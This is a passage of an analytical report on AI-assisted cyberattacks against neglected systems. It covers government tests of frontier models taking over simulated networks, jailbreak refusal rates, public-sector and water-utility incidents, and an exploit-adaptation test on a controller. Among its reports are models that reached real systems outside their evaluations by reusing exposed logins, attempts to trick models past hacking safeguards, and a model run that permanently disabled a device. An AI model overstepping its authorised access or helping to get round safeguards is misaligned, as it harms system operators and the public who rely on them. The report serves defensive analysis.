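| Network | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
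| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Both Astra models did original security research during the attacks, testing ideas and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its networks before.

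In the December test, the models no longer needed a route that the designers had left for them, which had been an important limit of the April test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for an attack was $168, which is less than the £200 assumed for an AI agent doing a specialist's work in the earlier example of the village clinic. The $168 covers only the use of the model, not the attacker's own time or the cost of first getting into the network.

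Zero Energy is weaker evidence about that initial entry because AISI accidentally gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore shows that they could take over the network from inside, but not whether they could have entered from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. For many neglected systems, entry is the easier part, as the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the Electoral Commission suggest.

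Success in every run on one network also doesn't show that a model would do as well on others. The newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 60% of its attempts. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack tasks from the security firm Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more ways in but also be harder to search.

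Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict with AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In AISI's tests, the model took over Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices, in every completed run. The two organisations may have defined a hardened target differently, and AISI's setup error may have helped the model. The disagreement concerns the best-protected systems, and neglected systems have far weaker defences.

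The Last Ones is probably a better model of a neglected network than Zero Energy is. It has no defenders, which is unrealistic for a bank but less so for a public body with weak monitoring, such as the US federal agency that attackers entered in 2024. But a real neglected network may contain equipment that AISI's networks did not, and its weaknesses may not connect into a route that an attacker could use.

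Zero Energy also complicates the argument about neglected systems. If AI can take over a carefully built network in every run, good maintenance may no longer keep attackers out, and neglected systems would not be in special danger. The NCSC's warning in response to the new models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes AI progress as changing the risk for "all organisations".

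Maintenance could still matter, because it slows attackers down. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, and a team watching its network could have noticed the attack and cut off the affected machines in that time. An organisation that takes three weeks to notice an intruder gains nothing from a 15-hour delay. It is unclear how much difference maintenance made, because AISI has not published Astra's time or cost on the weaker network.

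Models have improved much faster than governments replace old systems. AISI estimates how long a security task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects to replace its unsupported system in December 2028, two years after AISI's latest results. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in that time.

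That is an illustration, and AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve, so the estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Some of the uncertainty arises because the models do too well for the tasks to measure their limits. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, even though AISI restricted how much text it could process.

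### Closed programs and old languages

In most of the flaw-finding tests, the model could read the source code. An attacker targeting a tax agency's own program would usually have at most the compiled version, the form a computer runs, which is very hard for people to read.

Compiled code no longer gives closed commercial products much protection from the strongest models if an attacker can obtain a copy. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could work out how closed-source programs operate and develop exploits for them. AISI also tests this skill in its shorter tasks.

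There is much less public evidence about rare programming languages. Anthropic concentrated on programs in C and C++, which are common and have plenty of published examples. No comparable public test covers the COBOL and assembly language in the US Treasury's old systems, so nobody outside the companies and agencies concerned can say how well AI would find flaws there.

The results from C may not carry over to COBOL, even if a model reads COBOL fluently. Anthropic's researchers looked mainly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, partly because software can confirm them automatically. An important flaw in a benefits program might let the wrong clerk approve a payment. The program would not crash, and a model would need the agency's rules to recognise the mistake. Those rules may be hard to find if the people who wrote the program have retired and left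 little documentation.

However, attackers may be able to reach an agency's records without understanding the old program. At the Office of Personnel Management, a contractor's login was enough. An AI agent that took over the modern office computers around a COBOL system might find a user's password, and the rarity of the code would then not protect the records.

The owner of a closed system can let AI examine it from inside. AISI staff did this with a test version of their own research platform, using several models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems. British officials have scanned other government code in a similar way. AISI's platform is modern, so the exercise provides little evidence about legacy systems, but it shows that AI can find weaknesses in a real organisation's settings as well as in published source code. Neglected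 systems of any age can have such weaknesses, as the two-year-old council server with its factory password did.

### False alarms, missing defenders and disabled safeguards

Many of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, said advanced models did the equivalent of a year's testing of its defences in under three weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI gain customers when people believe their models are powerful. AISI has no such interest, and its results confirm the general claim that models can now carry out complete attacks. It has not checked the thousands of flaws Anthropic counted, but the surge in published flaws at Glasswing's partners makes a large number plausible.

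False alarms were a more serious limit before 2026 than they are now. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said Mythos Preview raised few false alarms overall, although four of its five reports on curl were wrong. Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Attackers can also test exploits and discard the ones that fail. Maintainers have to consider every credible report, so the remaining false alarms probably take up more of defenders' time than attackers'.

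AISI's results don't show what happens when people are watching the network and responding. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team, so the models did not have to hide from anyone. Irregular's results suggest that models are still weak at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on tasks that tested evading detection, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This weakness gives operators with good monitoring a real defence against AI-driven exploitation, but it hardly helps the least-monitored systems.

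AISI also tested the OpenAI models without the safeguards that make public versions refuse to help with hacking, so an ordinary user could not easily repeat the test. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at Astra with the same odds, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers risky. A long attack would also need the model to keep cooperating for hours, so one successful trick might not be enough.

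Safeguards apply only while a company controls access to the model. A criminal group that steals a model, or downloads an open one of similar ability, can run it without those safeguards. AISI notes that access to today's restricted capabilities may spread over time. A legacy system due to be replaced in several years may therefore face attackers who have these capabilities without the safeguards.

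## Attacks in which AI was reported to have been used

Only evidence from real attacks can settle the second half of the fourth premise, that attackers use AI systems to find and exploit flaws. For each attack, it matters whether AI did a substantial part of the work and whether the attackers got in through a weakness that the operator had long left unfixed. Since October 2026, the European Commission and the governments of Canada and the United Kingdom have reported attacks involving AI, but they have disclosed very little about how the attackers got in.

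### A campaign that the developer could observe

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model Claude, and attributed it to a group it called GTG-1002. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the AI agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through the networks and analysed the intelligence they collected. Palo Alto Networks calls the attack autonomous but says the AI followed a script, so people had planned at least part of it.

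The evidence that the attackers used AI is unusually direct because Anthropic runs the model for its customers and could see the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. Without such records, investigators have to infer AI use from traces left on a victim's network. Victims rarely have these records, and developers don't have them when attackers download an open model and run it on their own machines.

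Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't check whether the attackers exploited old vulnerabilities that the victims should have fixed. The case is good evidence that at least one group used AI to do much of the work of breaking in, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the victims had neglected their systems.

### Three public bodies in two months

For the attacks of autumn 2026 the public evidence comes from the victims and the press, not from an AI developer.

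| Victim | Confirmed | Inferred or reported | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, late November | A cyber attack, after which the department shut down online services | AI tools enabled the attack | Way in, attacker, what the AI did |
| Canada's export-permit system, late November | Unauthorised activity, after which officials took the system offline | The attackers appear to have used AI tools | Way in, attacker, what the AI did |
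| European Commission, October | A cyber attack | A particular AI tool was behind it | The Commission has not said which tools the attackers used |

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. Reports differ on when it took its online services down. Constantin's *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (2026) gives Thursday 26 November. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) reports that the Guardian gave Friday 27 November. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that the department detected the incident on Thursday night. The DWP (2026) posted the first official notice at 8:11 on Friday morning, when some services were already offline. The shutdown therefore began between Thursday night and early Friday, and Friday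 was the first full day without the services.

The 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not use their online accounts. The accounts returned on 2 December, but online services for pensions and for a disability benefit were still down that day, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was still warning claimants on 3 December that access might be intermittent. The department said throughout that it was making regular payments as normal, but some claimants reported late or missing payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*.

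The operator shut the service down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline had, so the length of the outage is a poor measure of how far the attackers got. The department said it had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost but was still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the claim about AI before a parliamentary committee on Monday 30 November. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, and a little later that the government was confirming the use of AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted the difference and reported that Burnham's office, Downing Street, said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, told MPs that this was what "we believe".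 The cautious statements are safer to rely on, because Burnham offered no evidence for his confirmation beyond the speed and nature of the activity.

The government has not disclosed which agency made the assessment, or whether AI agents ran the attack or only helped human attackers. "AI-enabled" could even mean that AI wrote a convincing email to an employee, which would not by itself be AI-driven exploitation. Burnham was also describing what officials observed "when the attack became apparent". If the attackers had already been inside for a while, fast activity at that point would be little evidence of how they had entered.

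There is also no public evidence that neglect let the attackers in. Helen Whately, the opposition's spokeswoman on benefits, pointed out that the department had listed cyber security as a high risk in its own annual report, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*. The listing shows that managers knew of the danger, but a department can recognise a high risk and still maintain its systems well. McFadden would not commit to publishing the full scope and origin of the attack, arguing that too much detail could help future attackers. That is a reasonable concern while the services are being restored, but without those details outsiders cannot check what role AI or neglect played. One of the reviews the government has ordered may eventually settle both questions.

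The department of Canada's government chief information officer announced on 30 November that it had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks, which it said "appears to be the result of" attackers using AI-enabled tools. The statement did not name any department. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that the foreign ministry had detected activity on 25 November and that the first target was NEXCOL, a system companies use to apply for import and export permits. The ministry took it offline and restored it on 28 November. Officials did not say whether the attackers had stolen data from it.

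The one hint about the weakness is a warning in the Canadian statement that some public web pages might go offline while staff applied security patches. The attackers may have used a flaw for which a patch was already available, but staff often install every outstanding patch after an attack, however the attackers got in, and some of the patches may have been new. NEXCOL stands for New Export Controls Online, which suggests that it isn't a legacy system, though it could still have been neglected.

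The European Commission's case is the hardest to assess. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions that a freely available AI tool was reportedly behind the October attack. The Commission had not publicly confirmed this. According to The Register, it had not said which AI tools the attackers used, and neither had the British and Canadian governments. Even if the report is right, knowing which tool was used does not show whether the Commission had left a weakness unfixed, because the same tool can try a factory password or a flaw published that morning.

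### The NCSC's statements from September to November

The NCSC sees many more incidents than any one victim does. Its statements changed noticeably during the autumn.

On 21 September David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, and that attacks using AI would probably increase. No increase was obvious yet. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) observed that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks.

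On 3 November the agency published its annual review, in which officials again saw a surge in the discovery of flaws but no corresponding rise in exploitation. The review also covered break-ins by attackers linked to foreign states. Martin reported that they often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which the victims had not installed an available patch soon enough. The NCSC did not attribute those break-ins to AI, so they support the second premise, that neglect lets attackers in, more than the fourth.

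Three weeks later, on 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some suffered downtime, and in others the attackers gained a foothold from which people or AI agents could continue the attack (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The attackers were using software that connects an AI model to ordinary security-testing tools, so the model can plan an attack, read the results and decide what to try next. Developers had made this software for authorised testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to look for its weaknesses.

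Constantin reported that Burnham also told the same committee hearing, on 30 November, that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

The statements of 3 and 24 November can both be true, even though the second dates the rise to September. The first was about whether exploitation had kept pace with a huge increase in discovered flaws, and a small group of attacks could grow quickly without changing the overall result. Attacks that use an exposed password to log in would not count in that comparison at all, because they do not exploit the newly discovered flaws. Timing probably mattered too. If Burnham's comparison is correct, there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in September and October combined, and nearly all of November's came after the review.

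His comparison also means that November's total was more than six times the monthly average from May to October. Without the actual figures, readers cannot tell how many attacks that was. For example, if the agency had logged two attacks a month from May to October, thirteen in November would fit his comparison.

### What makes a weakness familiar

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November, describes attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. The tools that the AI agents operated gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

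By "familiar weaknesses", the agency meant problems that organisations had never fixed, often as a result of years of technical debt, meaning work they had put off to save time or money. It specifically said that these were neither new flaws in how programs handle memory nor known flaws awaiting a patch, although Faisal's report calls them "unpatched". This part of the post appears in a Ukrainian news report, *Кібератаки, проведені штучним інтелектом, викрили роки слабкої турбони про кібербезпеку* (Сизов, 2026).

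The agency's examples include passwords and access keys that programmers had accidentally left in stored code, factory-set logins, services that required no login, mistakes in the files that set up an organisation's servers, and badly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Software updates cannot fix most of these vulnerabilities. A council with an exposed key, for example, has to cancel it and create another.

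Several of these weaknesses are also more typical of modern systems than of old ones. A web service that a department launched last year may well have its access keys in an online code store, which is unlikely for a tax program written in assembly language in the 1960s. The NCSC's evidence therefore supports the claim that neglected systems are in danger much more strongly than the claim that legacy systems are. The victims in that evidence are more like the invented council server, which is modern but still has its factory password, than like the eleven ageing federal systems in GAO's table.

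Some weaknesses on the list may have been recent mistakes rather than signs of neglect. For example, a programmer at a well-run hospital might publish a key by mistake on Monday, and the hospital's weekly check would find it on Friday. A human attacker might never notice it in those four days, but an AI agent could find it in minutes. The NCSC refers to years of technical debt, which suggests that long-standing weaknesses were common among the victims, but it has not published how many weaknesses had lasted for days and how many for years.

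In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. By late November 2026, AI-assisted attacks were rising, but those the agency described depended mainly on exposed logins and poor configuration. Attackers also use AI to exploit missing patches, as Google found with the framework that exploited flaws for which patches already existed. They may turn to exposed logins first because a working login saves them from writing or adapting an exploit.

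AI models behaved similarly when nobody intended an attack. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their developers' tests. Martin reported that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. These were accidents during security evaluations, so they are not evidence about criminals. But they make the NCSC's account more believable, because they are separate evidence that an AI agent looking for a way in often finds an easy one.

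### Why the pattern is better evidence than any one case

None of the three public bodies has said which weakness its attackers used, so their cases can't show whether neglect let AI-assisted attackers in. The NCSC's statement is more useful evidence because it covers weaknesses across many incidents. An NCSC incident handler co-wrote the post, and the agency judged that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This report earlier applied the same test, whether standard practice could have prevented the breach, to Equifax and the Electoral Commission.

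The NCSC's evidence is also less vulnerable to a mistake about any one attack. Most of it would remain even if the NCSC had wrongly labelled one incident in ten, whereas the British case would no longer count as evidence if investigators later found that no AI was involved at the DWP.

Others have seen similar activity outside Britain. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using one of the AI tools concerned. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Together with Anthropic's case, these reports are enough to establish the second half of the fourth premise, that attackers use AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses, and that they come from more than one country and type of group.

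The NCSC's account also fits the revised third premise, that the worst-maintained systems are in danger because more attackers can exploit existing weaknesses. The agency attributes much of the change to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Attackers who can succeed with these do not need the models that took over AISI's hardest network.

The agency's evidence is limited. It has not published the number of incidents, the victims' names or the share of attacks that used each weakness. It has also been telling organisations to "do the basics" for years, so its officials may notice incidents that support this advice more readily than those that don't. An AI agent that tries many ways in will normally succeed through the easiest. A victim that had closed that one could have prevented the attack that occurred, but the attackers might then have found a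 harder route or moved on to another organisation with the same weakness.

The evidence does not show how the risk to neglected systems compares with the risk to maintained ones either, because, as with the earlier inquiries, nobody has counted the organisations that had the same weaknesses and escaped.

### Attributing an attack to AI

Burnham's main argument was speed, which is weak evidence of AI use by itself because ordinary programs are fast too. WannaCry, for example, spread automatically in 2017, long before attackers had capable AI agents.

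Speed can be weak evidence that an attack involved AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI plays a substantial part in 30% of attacks on government departments, and that investigators see very fast activity in 90% of those attacks and in half of the others. Of 1,000 attacks, 270 would be fast and involve AI, and 350 would be fast without it. Learning that an attack was fast would raise the chance that AI was involved from 30% to only 44%.

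The "nature" of the activity could be much stronger evidence. If investigators saw behaviour that occurs in 90% of attacks with AI but only 10% of those without it, the chance that AI was used would rise to 79%. The NCSC has described one possible example, in which AI agents read the error message from a failed attempt and adjust the next one almost at once. A person would usually be slower, and a simple automated program would repeat the same attempts without adapting. British officials may have seen something like this at the DWP, but they have not said what they saw, so outsiders have to rely on their judgement.

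The best evidence that attackers used AI would be an AI developer's records of their requests, as in the GTG-1002 case, or a server seized by investigators that contained instructions to a model. Neither Britain nor Canada has published any technical evidence that AI was used.

Victims may also have reasons to blame AI. A minister looks less careless if the attackers used a new and alarming technology than if the department failed to change a password. Burnham had another reason, because at the same hearing he argued for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, and the attack was a vivid example of the danger. His claim may still be true, but these motives are a good reason to prefer Downing Street's wording until the government publishes more.

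The objection is weaker against the NCSC, because its explanation embarrasses the victims. If AI-assisted attackers mostly use weaknesses that organisations could have fixed years ago, AI is a poor excuse. Ministers who blame AI while accepting the NCSC's findings come close to admitting that somebody neglected a system, although nobody has shown that this happened at the DWP.

A more serious problem is that the agency's own figures may overstate AI's share of attacks, because victims are more likely to notice attacks that use AI. The agency describes these attacks as noisy, because the agents send large amounts of traffic and interact with anything they find, which makes them easy to detect. Irregular's tests suggest the same, since a leading model did much worse at evading detection than at breaking in. Suppose people carry out 100 break-ins by hand and victims notice 20% of them, while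 AI agents carry out 20 and victims notice 90%. Victims would report 20 break-ins by people and 18 by AI, so AI would seem responsible for almost half when its real share was one in six.

Noise alone can't explain an increase, because equally noisy attacks in August would have been just as easy to count. But after the FBI and others described what these attacks look like, analysts may have begun to recognize some incidents as AI-assisted that they would previously have recorded as ordinary automated attacks. This could explain some of the jump in November, but probably not all of it, since the free tools spread during the same year and the agency reported real downtime and intrusions.

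The count can also miss attacks that used AI. An attacker who has a model write one exploit and then works by hand may leave no sign of AI on the victim's network. The zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop would have been hard to link to AI from a victim's records alone.

These quieter attacks matter for the claim about neglect because the attackers best able to find new flaws with AI are probably also the most careful to avoid notice. If so, the incidents that reach the NCSC are weighted towards clumsy agents trying easy weaknesses, and "none of them new" may describe detected attacks better than it describes all attacks that use AI. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Recorded attacks could then fall while successful ones rise, and organisations with poor monitoring would be the last to detect them.

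## Industrial control systems and the harm a break-in can do

The fifth premise is that break-ins to neglected systems do serious harm. Most of the victims described so far lost records or the use of their computers. An industrial control system runs equipment, so an intruder may be able to stop a pump or open a valve. In July 2026 attackers temporarily shut down a water treatment plant in Minnesota this way.

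### How control systems differ from office networks

Most control systems rely on programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. Suppose a town fills its water tower with a pump. The controller starts the pump when the water falls below a set height and stops it when the tower is nearly full. Staff watch the level on a screen, perhaps miles away, and can change the settings from there.

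Such a program may not need to change for as long as the tower stands, so the controller can stay in service for decades, while an office would replace its computers several times. Many older controllers were designed when few were connected to the internet, and their designers assumed that only people on site could send them commands. Some therefore carry out any command they receive. Others can require a password, but nobody has set one.

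Patches are harder to install as well. An office computer restarts in minutes, but updating a controller can mean stopping the equipment it runs, and the town can't stop its only pump for longer than the water in its tower lasts. If a regulator has certified the equipment, engineers may have to retest the whole installation after an update. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies, urges operators to apply critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test every update on a separate system first and check that it works with their other equipment. A small utility may not have a spare system for these tests.

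### Whether an unchanged controller is neglected

Engineers can reasonably object to calling an unpatched controller "neglected". Suppose that installing a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and that attackers can reach the controller only from inside a locked building, so their chance of causing a similar outage is 0.1% a year. Even if the patch blocked every attack, it would take 20 years to prevent as many outages as it risks causing. If the controller is on the internet and the chance of an attack is 10% a year, it would take about ten weeks. Leaving a controller unpatched can therefore be the safe choice, but only while attackers can't reach it. The definition of neglect allows for this by excluding weaknesses that the operator has shielded.

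Many of the controllers that attackers targeted in 2026 had no such protection. CISA found that attackers in July most often got in through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described the targets as small utilities whose exposed controllers still had default passwords.

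Safe engineering requires neither the modem nor the widely known password. A private connection would let one employee look after a dozen remote sites just as well as a modem does. A shared password prevents lockouts in an emergency, but staff can also prevent them by keeping a new password in a safe place on site.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that contractors set up the equipment at many small and medium-sized utilities and leave default or weak passwords in place. The NSA advisory warns that owners who rely on contractors may not realise that outsiders can reach their controllers. A town that paid a specialist to secure its pump has hardly been careless, but the pump is just as easy to break into.

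TechRadar noted that CISA had given the same advice after an earlier round of attacks, also on devices that were online with default passwords. That criticism is fairer to some utilities than to others, because the advisory on the 2026 campaign, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), covered only one maker's controllers when it first appeared on 7 April. The agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric on 22 July, only days before the attacks in Minnesota.

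There are few good figures on how many utilities pay attention to such warnings. About 420 of roughly 151,000 American water plants take part in WaterISAC, through which the sector shares security information. Corman, an expert quoted in the Inquirer, concluded that under half a percent were "paying attention to cybersecurity". This is too harsh, because a utility can protect its controllers without joining, and only about a third of the plants serve residential communities all year. Even if all the members were in that third, fewer than 1% of those plants would be taking part.

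### From getting in to doing damage

Getting into a controller is usually easier than disrupting a service, and causing physical damage on purpose is harder still. An attacker may need only to find a controller that is reachable from the internet and still has its default password. In November 2023 attackers got into a controller at a municipal pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. According to an FBI advisory, the same campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

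To disrupt a service, the attacker must also stop the equipment or take control of it from the staff. In July 2026 attackers did this by changing passwords and settings so that staff could not connect to the controllers. This method requires little knowledge of water treatment and works much the same way at many sites, which helps explain how attackers could target more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days. The effects varied widely, according to accounts in Cybersecurity Dive, CPO Magazine and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

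| Place and date | What attackers did | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, November 2023 | Got into a controller at a pumping station | No major disruption |
| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 | Disabled the computerised controls | Well and treatment plant stopped until operators restored them |
| Two New Jersey utilities, July 2026 | Temporarily cut off remote monitoring or control | None, because staff ran the equipment by hand |
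| Other US utilities, July 2026 | Locked staff out of controllers | At some, loss of pressure, brief suspensions of supply or sewage floods |

CISA counted more than 100 water systems that attackers had targeted in July, but not all lost service. Intelligence officials told reporters they suspected Iran. The federal government had not confirmed Iran's involvement by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

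The sewage floods show that an attacker who can disrupt a system may need no further skill to cause physical harm. A town with a full water tower can manage without its pump for hours, but sewage keeps arriving when a pump stops. Drinking water is also at risk once the pressure drops, because water from the surrounding soil can seep into cracked pipes. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in a joint statement that untreated groundwater could contaminate pipes, ASIS International reported. CPO Magazine's description of the attacks as no risk to water safety is therefore too reassuring, although utilities reported that water quality had not suffered.

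An attacker who wants to damage equipment or injure people usually has to understand the particular process, including which limits keep it safe and what protects it besides the controller. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller does.

At least one group appears to have acquired some of this knowledge. At an unnamed American victim, the FBI found that attackers had loaded an altered program onto a controller. The program kept the functions that later stages of the process needed but overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. During the campaign, attackers also disabled automatic shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could have become unsafe without the staff knowing. The agencies reported disruption and financial loss at some victims. Removing a protection causes damage only if the process also exceeds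 its limits, but it is much more serious than changing a password.

Even well-resourced attackers can fail. Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC estimated 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

### Harm without damaged equipment

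The June 2024 attack on a pathology supplier in London did far more measurable harm than the one at Aliquippa, although it didn't involve industrial control systems. Pathology laboratories test blood and tissue, and doctors often can't treat a patient safely until they have the results. A hospital may therefore have to postpone operations even if its own computers are working.

An attack on one supplier led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office. That total of 11,862 is about 60% of the estimated 19,500 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry, which disrupted 80 trusts. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a count of postponements and the other an estimate of cancellations. Hospitals that share a supplier are exposed to its weaknesses even if they repair their own systems.

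Postponements are only a rough measure of harm, because a month's delay may not matter for a routine check but could be dangerous for cancer surgery. The figures also don't show whether the supplier had neglected its systems, so the case supports the fifth premise but not the second.

A Scottish case connects neglect and harm more directly. In November 2023, ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for the Western Isles. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a report by the Accounts Commission, which oversees the auditing of Scottish councils. The report found that many of the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited had been identified in 2021–22, but the council had never fixed them. Two years after the attack, the council was still working through service backlogs.

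### What AI has done with controllers

The public accounts of the July water attacks describe exposed modems and default passwords but do not mention AI. The evidence that attackers use AI against controllers comes from the August NSA advisory. The agencies behind it had seen attackers use AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers and disguise the scripts as monitoring software. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

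The advisory describes AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, but gives no measurements. A test by the security company Forescout in summer 2026 measured a less dramatic effect. Its researchers had already written an exploit that let them run their own code on one model of WAGO controller, and they checked whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt it to a similar WAGO model. Water utilities use controllers of this general kind, although WAGO is not one of the three makers named in the FBI advisory.

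The researchers gave Claude the working exploit, a copy of the second controller's software and a real device to practise on. The first model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6, crashed the device but did not take control of it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after the researchers steered it away from dead ends and showed it which part of the software to examine. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $536.

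After that, Claude produced two working variations in only 12 minutes, which made the controller send harmless test messages. The researchers then tried to have Claude build a program for controlling the controller remotely over a longer period. One of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller.

Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI, and that attackers have easier ways to disrupt a plant. On this evidence, attackers can delegate part of such an attack to AI, but it is still difficult to carry out.

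The result probably understates what newer models can do. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit by itself, whereas Mythos Preview did so many times. The cost is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker could reuse the exploit on other controllers of the same model running the same software. Disabling a controller would also be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump, though it would be a failure for a spy.

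The advisory and the test can be reconciled because their targets differed in difficulty. Forescout chose a hard target, a closed device that the model had to control through a flaw deep in the device's software. The attackers in the advisory were looking for exposed controllers with known flaws or weak logins, and AI needs much less skill to help with those. Neither case shows AI damaging the machinery that a controller runs, although Forescout's test did ruin the controller.

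### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC forecast that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to hit Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. On the NCSC's fixed scale, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence behind the NCSC's assessments, which also use information from industry, academic work and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

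The agency says it bases its forecast mainly on weaknesses that British organisations have tolerated for decades and that attackers can now find and exploit on a large scale. O'Sullivan reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand existing techniques, and seldom to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. The NCSC classed 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, compared with 89 two years earlier, so the forecast does not extend a rising trend in serious incidents.

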